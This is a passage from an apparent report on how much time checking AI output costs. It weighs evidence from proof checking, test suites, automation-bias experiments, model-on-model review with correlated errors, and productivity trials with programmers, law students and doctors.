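A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows fixed logical rules. To use one on software, a developer states a property the code must have, such as never producing a number too large for the computer to store. Other tools turn the code and the property into lemmas, small mathematical statements that together imply the property. Either a person or a model can write the proofs of these lemmas, because the checker rejects any proof with a false step.

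In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model search for such proofs. Their system, AutoRocq, uses GPT-4.1 to propose steps and Rocq, an established proof checker, to test them. On one lemma, 48 of the 59 attempted steps failed, but the system found a valid proof in 157 seconds. A human expert needed 20 minutes. The average cost was $1.22 per lemma.

Using GPT-4.1, AutoRocq proved only 30.9% of the lemmas from a standard set of test programs and 12 of 60 from the Linux kernel. Newer models would probably prove more. When the system fails to prove a lemma, the reviewer learns little, because the lemma may be false or just hard to prove.

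A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. In the earlier deposit example, a developer who misread the rule could write that the function reports any single deposit of 10,000 or more. The faulty code does this, so the proof would succeed. A compliance officer still has to check the written property against the rule, although one sentence is quicker to read than a program.

Tests give weaker evidence than proofs, but a large test suite can replace a lot of reading. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked at once, and the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, whose employer Anthropic makes the model, estimates that three engineers would have needed about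 a year.

Nobody could have read the million added lines in that time. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes. He merged the new code after confirming that the tests were really running and that every one passed on all six platforms.

The port still introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an "assert" statement, but Rust omits the code inside a "debug_assert" from the version users normally receive, so any necessary work there stopped happening.

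Bun was an unusually favourable case because the old program already defined the correct behaviour and years of earlier work had produced the tests. A firm that needs a new tax calculation has no old program or existing tests to check against, so the time it spends on verification includes writing the tests.

For written work, the quickest check is to look up whether each source exists. Checking whether the source supports the claim takes much longer. HalluHard's annotators spent ten hours on about 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim. That includes the time spent picking out the claims, and Fan and colleagues explain that the annotators first had to understand the papers. Checking ten claims should therefore take less time if they are all about one source than if each is about a different one.

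At five minutes a claim, the 40-claim memo described earlier would take three hours and 20 minutes to check, a third of the ten hours needed to write it by hand. A lawyer may be faster with familiar cases and slower with obscure ones. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found that newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document than older models do, and that those cases are less famous. Checking a whole document can therefore take longer even if the error rate falls.

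Checking is faster when the reviewer already knows the facts. *For the record* reviews simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI draft of a consultation note. Clinicians who had just heard the patient did not have to look up what the patient had said.

AI drafting can save less time when the text is short. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers found errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted messages, and that physicians may spend more time editing them than they would writing their own.

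Redoing the analysis takes the most effort of any check, but it is sometimes the only way to find an omission or a mistaken assumption. The reviewer of the tritium simulation found the missing term because they knew what the equation should contain. In written work, a reviewer can redo the analysis behind the most important conclusions and use easier checks for the rest.

### How reviewers miss errors

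Reviewers often miss errors even after spending the time to check, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

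When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures may not carry over to ordinary practice, since the product was fictitious and the researchers chose how often it was wrong. The radiologists were also judging images, so the experiment cannot show whether fluent prose makes the problem worse. The review calls that concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

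A 2025 trial in Pakistan more closely resembled chatbot use. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and the researchers had planted serious errors in one version of those suggestions.

Physicians randomly assigned to flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those assigned to error-free ones. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Everyone in the trial had the training, so the trial cannot show whether training helps, but flawed suggestions still lowered the scores of trained physicians.

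Showing a model's reasoning may not help people catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading AI diagnosis often kept a wrong answer or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found stronger effects used online workers who had no stake in the result.

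In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before they saw the AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected their own mistake. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice misled them, but it seemed to make those errors larger.

Reviewers may be better at checking plain facts than judgements. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. One error is very little evidence, but the result makes sense, because it is easier to confirm from a chart whether someone applied a splint than to confirm a mammogram's rating from the image.

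People also check less when checking is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Reviewers are therefore most likely to skip the laborious checks, such as reading a whole judgment, that would show that a model had misdescribed a source.

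People also become less vigilant when errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model becomes more accurate.

A record of edits does not show how carefully someone checked a draft. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-written notes unchanged. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, and some physicians may not have read them closely. An office can learn more by planting known errors in a few drafts, counting how many its reviewers find, and removing the rest before anyone uses the documents.

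### Models that check models

A second model can look for errors far more cheaply than a person can. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors at about four cents per error.

Pooling every system's results raised the number of errors found to 93, but running the same model three times found no more. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all its measures, and no system flagged its absence.

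The main burden may be the time people spend assessing the models' comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. If a person needs three minutes to assess each one, a paper takes more than two and a half hours. Litvak did not measure how many comments were false alarms, and some probably identified real flaws in the original papers.

Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real legal briefs and many with planted citation errors. Their best system used GPT-5 and could search legal databases.

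| Planted error | Share found |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

A database look-up is enough to find an invented case or a mismatched name, but finding the other errors requires access to the opinion. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute the poor result on page numbers to free databases, which often lack the official pagination.

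The system found 82.8% of the errors overall, and its F1 score, which combines finding errors and avoiding false alarms, was 60.5%. These figures imply that about half its alarms were false. A few alarms counted as false were correct, since the system also found more than ten genuine mistakes that the briefs' human authors had missed. In ordinary briefs, where fewer citations are wrong, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

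A checker does better when it can read the full source. HalluHard's automatic judge agreed with the human annotators on 87.9% of content decisions, compared with 81.8% for an older judge that was given only short search extracts. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, which is a rough ceiling for any judge.

### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

When a second model raises no objection, the draft may be right, or both models may be wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

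p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.64% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong about 4.8% of the time, more than seven times as often.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that correlation from a test in which models chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a separate group of ten judges based on smaller open models, the average correlation was only 0.21, yet the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

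Models from different companies can share errors because they learn from much of the same text and go through similar post-training, although Hossain and colleagues did not establish the cause.

Using a checker from another company is not enough to avoid shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models by applying probes to their internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. A more accurate checker is likely to help more than one from another family.

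These results are compatible with Litvak's. Different models find different errors, so several checkers can produce a better list of possible problems, but their agreement that a draft has no problems is much weaker evidence.

A checker's accuracy also depends on the information it is given. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. False notes that a safeguard existed reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it. Checking each note separately against the code recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could have been due to chance.

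A checker should not receive the author's assurance that all the citations are correct. Sumner used a similar safeguard for Bun. Two or more reviewing models saw only the code changes, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found errors the compiler had missed, including one that freed the same memory twice.

An accountable person can reasonably rely on software to confirm that sources exist, if the rules allow it and the office has tested the tool on its own documents. Relying on it to confirm that citations describe their sources accurately is riskier. Suppose ten of 100 citations misdescribe their source. A checker that finds 84% of these errors will still miss one or two, and the reviewer won't know which. The reviewer can start with the citations the checker flags, but should still read the sources behind the most important claims.

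### What a clean sample supports

If reading every source costs too much, a reviewer can check a random sample. By the earlier formula, n randomly chosen claims are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a compliance office checks 300 of a model's claims and finds no errors, the result supports the statement that fewer than 1% of the model's claims are wrong. At five minutes per claim, the check takes 25 hours. To support "under 0.1%", the office would need to find no errors in 3,000 claims, which would take 250 hours to check. If it finds one error among the 300, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

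The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only a share d, the limit becomes about 3/(nd). For example, if reviewers find no errors in 300 claims but typically catch only half of the errors present, the office can say only that the error rate is under 2%. One way to estimate d is to plant errors in the sample and measure the share that reviewers find.

The claims should also come from many documents, because 300 claims from ten memos may repeat the same few mistakes and so provide less evidence than 300 claims from 300 memos. The result applies only to the tool and the type of work in the sample. The office needs a new sample when the vendor changes the model, since error rates can change substantially within weeks, as Gemini 4 Argon's measured rate did.

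Sampling takes little time per document in an office that produces many similar ones. If the office writes 500 memos a year, a 25-hour sample averages three minutes per memo, compared with three hours and 20 minutes to check all 40 claims in each. But an error rate just under 1% would still leave almost 200 wrong claims in those memos, and the sample would not show where they are.

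## What remains of the productivity gain

Checking can take a third or more of the time the work itself would take, and the model may still save time overall. To find out, the formula for net gain needs one more cost. It has so far counted the errors that remain in work done with a model, but people also make errors without one. With both included, the formula is

net gain = (T + E₀) − (G + V + R + E)

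E₀ is the expected cost of errors in work done without the model. As before, T stands for the work without the model, and the other terms stand for generation, checking, repair and remaining errors.

### A 40-claim memo

The figures in this example are invented, except for the checking time of five minutes a claim, which was the pace of HalluHard's annotators.

For example, a lawyer might take eight hours to write a memo with 40 factual claims. With a model, she might spend half an hour on the draft and 3.3 hours checking it. If four claims are wrong and each takes 20 minutes to fix, the corrections add 1.3 hours. The total is 5.2 hours, a saving of 2.8 hours, or 35%.

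This assumes that she finds every error. If she misses a tenth of them, an average of 0.4 errors remain in each memo. If each one later takes ten hours to fix, for example through calls to the client and a corrected filing, that adds four hours per memo, and using the model takes more time than it saves. But the memos she writes without the model have errors too. If they average 0.2 errors each, fixing them adds two hours per memo.

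| Hours per memo | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or drafting | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Checking | – | 3.3 |
| Repair | – | 1.3 |
| Errors that remain | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The saving is now about 0.8 hours, or 8%. (The table ignores the eight minutes she saves by not repairing the errors she misses.)

Some of these inputs matter much more than others. The next table shows the saving after halving each one and leaving the rest alone.

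| Input halved | Saving, in hours |
|---|---|
| Share of claims the model gets wrong, from 10% to 5% | 3.5 |
| Share of errors the check misses, from 10% to 5% | 2.8 |
| Checking time per claim, from 5 minutes to 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cost of a missed error, from 10 hours to 5 | 1.8 |
| Repair time per wrong claim, from 20 minutes to 10 | 1.5 |
| Drafting time, from 30 minutes to 15 | 1.1 |
| Errors in the memo written by hand, from 0.2 to 0.1 | −0.2 |

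The model's error rate matters most because every wrong claim takes time to repair and may also go undetected. Faster drafting hardly helps. The saving also depends heavily on the lawyer's own accuracy. If she makes half as many errors by hand, as in the last row, the model no longer saves her anything.

The example is close to break-even, so small changes can turn the saving into a loss. The saving disappears if checking takes 6.25 minutes a claim instead of five, or if she misses 12% of the errors instead of 10%. If she misses 30%, the firm loses about seven hours per memo by using the model. But if the model gets only 1% of claims wrong, the firm saves 5.6 hours, even though she still checks all 40 claims.

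### The price of a missed error

Firms often do not know what a missed error costs them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes calculating the highest cost at which the tool still pays:

break-even cost per error = time saved ÷ extra errors that remain

In the memo example, the lawyer saves 2.8 hours, but 0.2 more errors remain than if she had worked by hand. Using the model therefore saves time overall only if each additional error takes less than about 14 hours to correct. It saves time on an internal note whose errors take an afternoon to correct, but not on a filing whose errors take a week.

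Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% got it right. The tool saved 11.5 minutes per task, or 30%, but added 24.5 errors per 100 tasks, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes.

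A trial therefore has to measure both time and errors to be useful here. The timing has to continue until the work is fit to hand over, so that it includes the checking.

### Programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by researchers at METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

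The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but their work took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

The 19% increase in task time includes checking, because the developers reported all the time they spent on a task, including time spent on changes that their projects' reviewers asked for. In a sample of screen recordings, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when AI was allowed. If that share held for all the tasks, reviewing and cleanup took about 11 of the 119 minutes spent on a task that would have taken 100 without AI. The developers also spent time prompting the AI, waiting for its answers and sitting idle.

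The projects had high standards and normally reviewed code before accepting it, but nobody graded the code separately. Lijo re-analysed the data and found that developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it was not, though the difference could be due to chance.

Lijo also shows how much the result depends on how the times are averaged. AI increased the time for a typical task by 19%, but total hours by 24%. Because each developer did each task only once, either with or without AI, nobody can tell which tasks AI helped. The data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

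In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger.

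The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged participation too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

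Some developers reported that the quality of their work, or how much they tested and documented it, differed depending on whether they had used AI. If so, even an accurate time estimate would not compare equivalent work.

The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. It is still good evidence about how well people judge their own speed, since the developers' estimates were wrong by almost 40 percentage points after weeks of using the tools.

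The programmers also worked under conditions that made AI less useful. They knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers who used GitHub's Copilot took 56% less time, but their task was to write a very basic web server that automatic tests could check. Converting Bun from Zig to Rust was a much larger task, but existing tests did most of the checking there too.

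### Law students

Two trials have measured both time and quality in legal work, although it has no equivalent of a test suite. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) had law students complete tasks such as analysing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter, using OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources) or no AI.

According to LawSites (2025), 127 students took part, and both tools saved time on five of the six assignments. o1-preview cut the time by 12% to 28%, and Vincent cut it by 14% to 37%. Quality improved on four assignments, mainly because the work was clearer, better organised and more professional. Evidence that the tools made the work more accurate was mixed.

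According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), students reported their own working time in minutes, which would include any checking they chose to do. Law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The researchers defined productivity as the average of these five scores divided by the number of minutes.

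That definition suits general office work better than compliance. A memo that scores 1 on accuracy and 7 on everything else still averages 5.8. A student who wrote it quickly would count as highly productive, even though nobody could file the memo.

The productivity figures also look larger than the changes in time and quality would suggest. An earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports productivity gains of up to 140% for o1-preview, but its largest improvement in quality and largest reduction in time were each about 28%. Even if both occurred on the same assignment, quality per minute calculated from these averages would rise by only 78%. The researchers may have calculated productivity for each student first, in which case a few very fast students would raise the average. The revised abstract reports a range of 50% to 130% for the two tools. The time reductions are a better basis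 for estimating the hours a firm would save.

The students' finished work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent, and Vincent's total was about the same as without AI. Students used each tool for roughly 250 assignments, so if no assignment had more than one hallucination, about one in 23 had one with o1-preview and one in 85 with Vincent. These errors remained after the students had the chance to remove them. By the break-even formula, Vincent gives a net gain for almost any loss from each hallucination, because it saved time and added hardly any hallucinations. This calculation leaves out other kinds of error.

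The second trial is closer to compliance work, because the task was to check documents against a statute. When a company that has bought a consumer's debt sues and the consumer does not respond, a court can grant a default judgment. In California, court staff must first confirm that the case meets certain requirements, for example that the company sued within four years of the last payment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool with GPT-4.1 that assesses each requirement and cites the evidence (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

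The tool first picks out quotations and tables from the case file. Software then looks for each one in the original document and discards any it cannot find. The model writes its recommendation from what is left. The reviewer can open the page with the quotation highlighted, and so has the evidence from the start of the review.

In the trial, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. Students without the tool took about 49 seconds per requirement, and those with it took about 37, a reduction of 25.9%. The website timed them, so the figure includes the time they spent checking the tool's output. The researchers scored every decision against the majority view of three trained annotators. Students with the tool were right 5.3 percentage points more often. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but accepted some that they would probably have avoided on their own.

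The saving was largest where the evidence was spread over many pages. It was 34% for the date of last payment, but only 7%, which could easily be chance, for whether the file included a contract or credit statement. Much of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The evidence that the tool helped students find serious defects is weaker. Such defects came up 11 times in each group, and the students caught eight without the tool and nine with it.

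The saving may also be smaller in practice, because the Los Angeles court's attorneys average about four minutes per case, while the students had up to ten. The trial is still good evidence against premise 4 for work of this kind, because an older model saved a quarter of the time with all the checking included.

Revising a draft with AI can be less successful. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes an experiment with about 100 law students, in which those who used AI to summarise legal sources did the task faster and 50% to 70% better. When everyone later used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved but strong ones sometimes got worse. A lawyer who has already checked a good draft would therefore need to check it again after an AI revision. The memo example does not allow for this second check.

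### Doctors

Most of the recent trials in medicine concern AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that scribes cut documentation time by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day without loss of note quality. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes what appears to be the same trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three groups of 22.

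A larger study of 8,581 clinicians, summarised in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, found a similar saving, although the 1,809 who used scribes had chosen to do so. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, they spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation, or about 3% of the scheduled time, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system as a whole. They may have spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the system.

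The remaining productivity gain is much smaller than some headline results suggest. In a simulation of primary care, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a 69.1% reduction in documentation time, from 36.3% of the consultation to 11.2%. But the total consultation, including the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing the note, was not significantly shorter.

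AI scribes also leave errors for the doctor to find. In a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians, described in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. 24x7 reported one mild patient safety event. These findings don't give an error rate, which is needed to calculate a break-even cost.

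AI can also improve doctors' work while slowing them down. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, included in Lijo's review of the evidence, physicians who used AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. A hospital might gladly accept this, though anyone looking only for time savings would consider it a failure.

| Trial | Time with AI | Was checking counted? | Was quality graded? |
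|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, 16 developers | 19% longer | Yes | No, apart from normal code review |
| METR, 57 developers | 18% shorter (returning) and 4% shorter (new), both uncertain | Yes, but developers with several agents struggled to report time | No separate grade in the time estimates |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 law students | 12% to 37% shorter on five of six assignments | As much as students chose to do | Yes, by law professors |
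| Worledge and colleagues, 66 law students | 26% shorter | Yes | Yes, against annotators' decisions |
| UW Health, 66 clinicians | About 22 minutes a day less documentation | Probably, as part of documentation | Yes, with no loss of note quality |

The evidence for accounting is weaker. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) studied firms that had chosen to use AI, and these firms may already have differed from others. Only a side experiment assigned AI at random.

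### When an expert reviews every draft

For OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, accounting and nursing. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The benchmark's estimates show that a large saving shrinks quickly once people review the models' work.

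The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, by their own estimate. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a result, and preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the task whenever the model's work is not better, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

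This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model and saves 44 minutes, or 11%. With GPT-4o, whose work won 12.5% of the time, the same method would take longer than working without a model. If the expert instead keeps asking GPT-5 for new drafts until one is good enough, the process is 1.39 times as fast, assuming every new draft has the same 39% chance of being good enough.

The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the expert discards every draft that does not beat a professional's. When other experts reviewed the losing drafts, they classed only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable, or even better than the professional's work. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, GPT-5 would make the work about 2.2 times as fast.

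Lijo calculates an upper limit from the same figures. Even if every draft were perfect, drafting and review would take 113.5 minutes, so the work could be at most 3.6 times as fast. Faster models would barely raise that limit, because 109 of those minutes are review. A better model would help more. If experts accepted 80% of its first drafts and redid the rest, the work would be about 2.1 times as fast, compared with 1.12 times for GPT-5.

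The review time is approximate, since the experts were grading work for a benchmark and did not have to sign it. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or less than 2% of all its drafts, contained such a mistake. If a reviewer let one through in every 100 tasks, the 44-minute saving would disappear once each mistake took up more than about 73 hours, which could easily happen in law or medicine.

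### When a full check is worth the time

GDPval's estimate assumes that someone reviews every draft. Such review is worthwhile only if the model makes enough errors, as Lijo shows in an experiment that used one model to write financial briefs and another to check them.

Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs containing nine figures about three companies, taken from quarterly reports that the companies had filed after the models' training data ended. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed drafts, some with a wrong figure that Lijo had planted. Its instructions put the cost of looking up a figure at three minutes and the cost of a missed error at ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore cost 27 minutes, and a full check was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above

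27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%

When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, no brief went out with a wrong figure. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. A timesheet would have recorded only the saving. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not help much.

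Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so reviewing those drafts brought no benefit. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. By the rule for clean samples, this result suggests that Haiku's error rate is below about 2.1%. That is under the 4.5% threshold, so an office with these costs could stop reviewing every brief.

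The result applies to short briefs with figures that anyone can look up, and the reviewers were models rather than people. Still, it shows how a firm could use measurement to spend less on checking. The firm cannot save this money, however accurate the model is, where a rule requires a person to check every item, as the Tenth Circuit's rule will for citations.

### Checking that moves to other people

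The time that one person saves can become work for someone else. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues report a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI had evidently made it easier to produce ideas than to test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the most important question for policymakers and research funders.

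The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and the developers in METR's study were badly wrong about theirs. The growing backlog is probably more reliable evidence, because it is easier to see that untested ideas are piling up than to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

The extra work may fall on a colleague who receives a polished but unchecked draft. If the lawyer in the memo example sends on the model's draft without reading it, she spends half an hour instead of eight hours, and her timesheet shows a saving of 94%. Her colleague must then spend 4.7 hours checking and correcting the draft. If the colleague assumes that the lawyer has already done this, all four errors reach the client.

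According to BriefGlance's *The AI Productivity Paradox*, 69% of AI users surveyed for the Work AI Index admitted to passing on AI-generated work that they had not verified, did not fully understand or could not confidently stand behind. This is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the survey may count people who did it only once and the three faults differ in seriousness. For example, a person can verify every figure in a report and still not fully understand it.

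### The "hallucination tax"

Companies that sell AI services often give a figure for the hours workers spend checking AI output each week. The best known is 4.3 hours, which appears in Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* and in material from ViviScape, which adds that this costs $14,200 per employee per year. FDM's *Artificial Intelligence Insights for Organisations* gives roughly 4.5 hours. All three present their figure as established fact, but its origin is unclear. A firm cannot apply it to its own staff without knowing who answered, what they were asked and how much they used AI.

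The figures are also hard to reconcile. Checking for 4.3 hours a week takes about 224 hours a year, so $14,200 per employee implies about $64 an hour, more than the average of about $54 for the experienced professionals' work in GDPval. ViviScape also says that hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion worldwide in 2024. That total would pay for checking by only 4.7 million people at $14,200 each, with nothing left for the losses that hallucinations cause. These figures deserve no weight until someone identifies the research behind them.

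Another widely reported figure has a known source but a weak method, because it relies on managers' guesses about other people's time. The AI company UnlikelyAI published a survey of 1,000 decision-makers, who estimated that their staff spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI tools and 2 hours 30 minutes verifying or redoing the output, according to Onrec. As DIGIT reports, 99% said that their staff regularly check the output, but the kinds of "check" in the survey include ignoring the output entirely. UnlikelyAI then scaled the estimate up to more than £29 billion a year in wages at large British employers. The survey compares checking time with time spent using AI, not with time saved, so it does not show that AI is a waste of time.

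The Work AI Index gives a higher figure, 6.4 hours a week, which BriefGlance describes as 37% of the time people spend on AI. By coincidence, Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* also gives 37%, but as the share of the time saved that people lose to correcting, rewriting or clarifying poor output.

Workday sells business software, and its figures rely on employees' self-reports, but they are closer to measuring net gain and are at least consistent with each other. Workday puts rework at 1.5 weeks per employee per year, or about 1.25 hours per working week. If that is 37% of the time saved, the gross saving is about 3.4 hours a week, which is within the one to seven hours that 85% of employees reported saving. About 2.1 hours a week would remain after rework.

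That survey covers office work in general, where people can leave many outputs unchecked. In the memo example, the lawyer saves 7.5 hours on drafting but spends 4.7 of them (62%) checking and repairing the draft, not counting any errors she misses.

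## Human error and the other reasons firms hold back

Language models make errors in compliance work, but so do the people who would otherwise do it. If a lawyer's memos are no more reliable than a model's, hallucination is a weak reason to prefer the lawyer's. Hallucination may also have little effect on whether firms use AI, either because other problems stop them first or because they know about the errors and use it anyway.

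### How often professionals make mistakes

In 2020, Bell and colleagues published a survey of 22,889 American patients who had read their doctors' notes. About 21% had found what they thought was a mistake, and about 42% of those patients considered it serious. Some of them were probably wrong, and patients can't spot many clinical errors. The 21% is also a share of patients, who may have read several notes each, so it isn't comparable with the 1.47% of sentences that contained a hallucination in the AI-written notes described earlier.

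Audits have a higher failure rate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, found that firms had signed their opinions without enough supporting evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The firms' own reviewers had already passed this work. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

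Trials discussed earlier also point to human error. Law students working without AI missed three of 11 serious defects in debt cases, and software maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had previously accepted.

### Lawyers and AI tools on the same tasks

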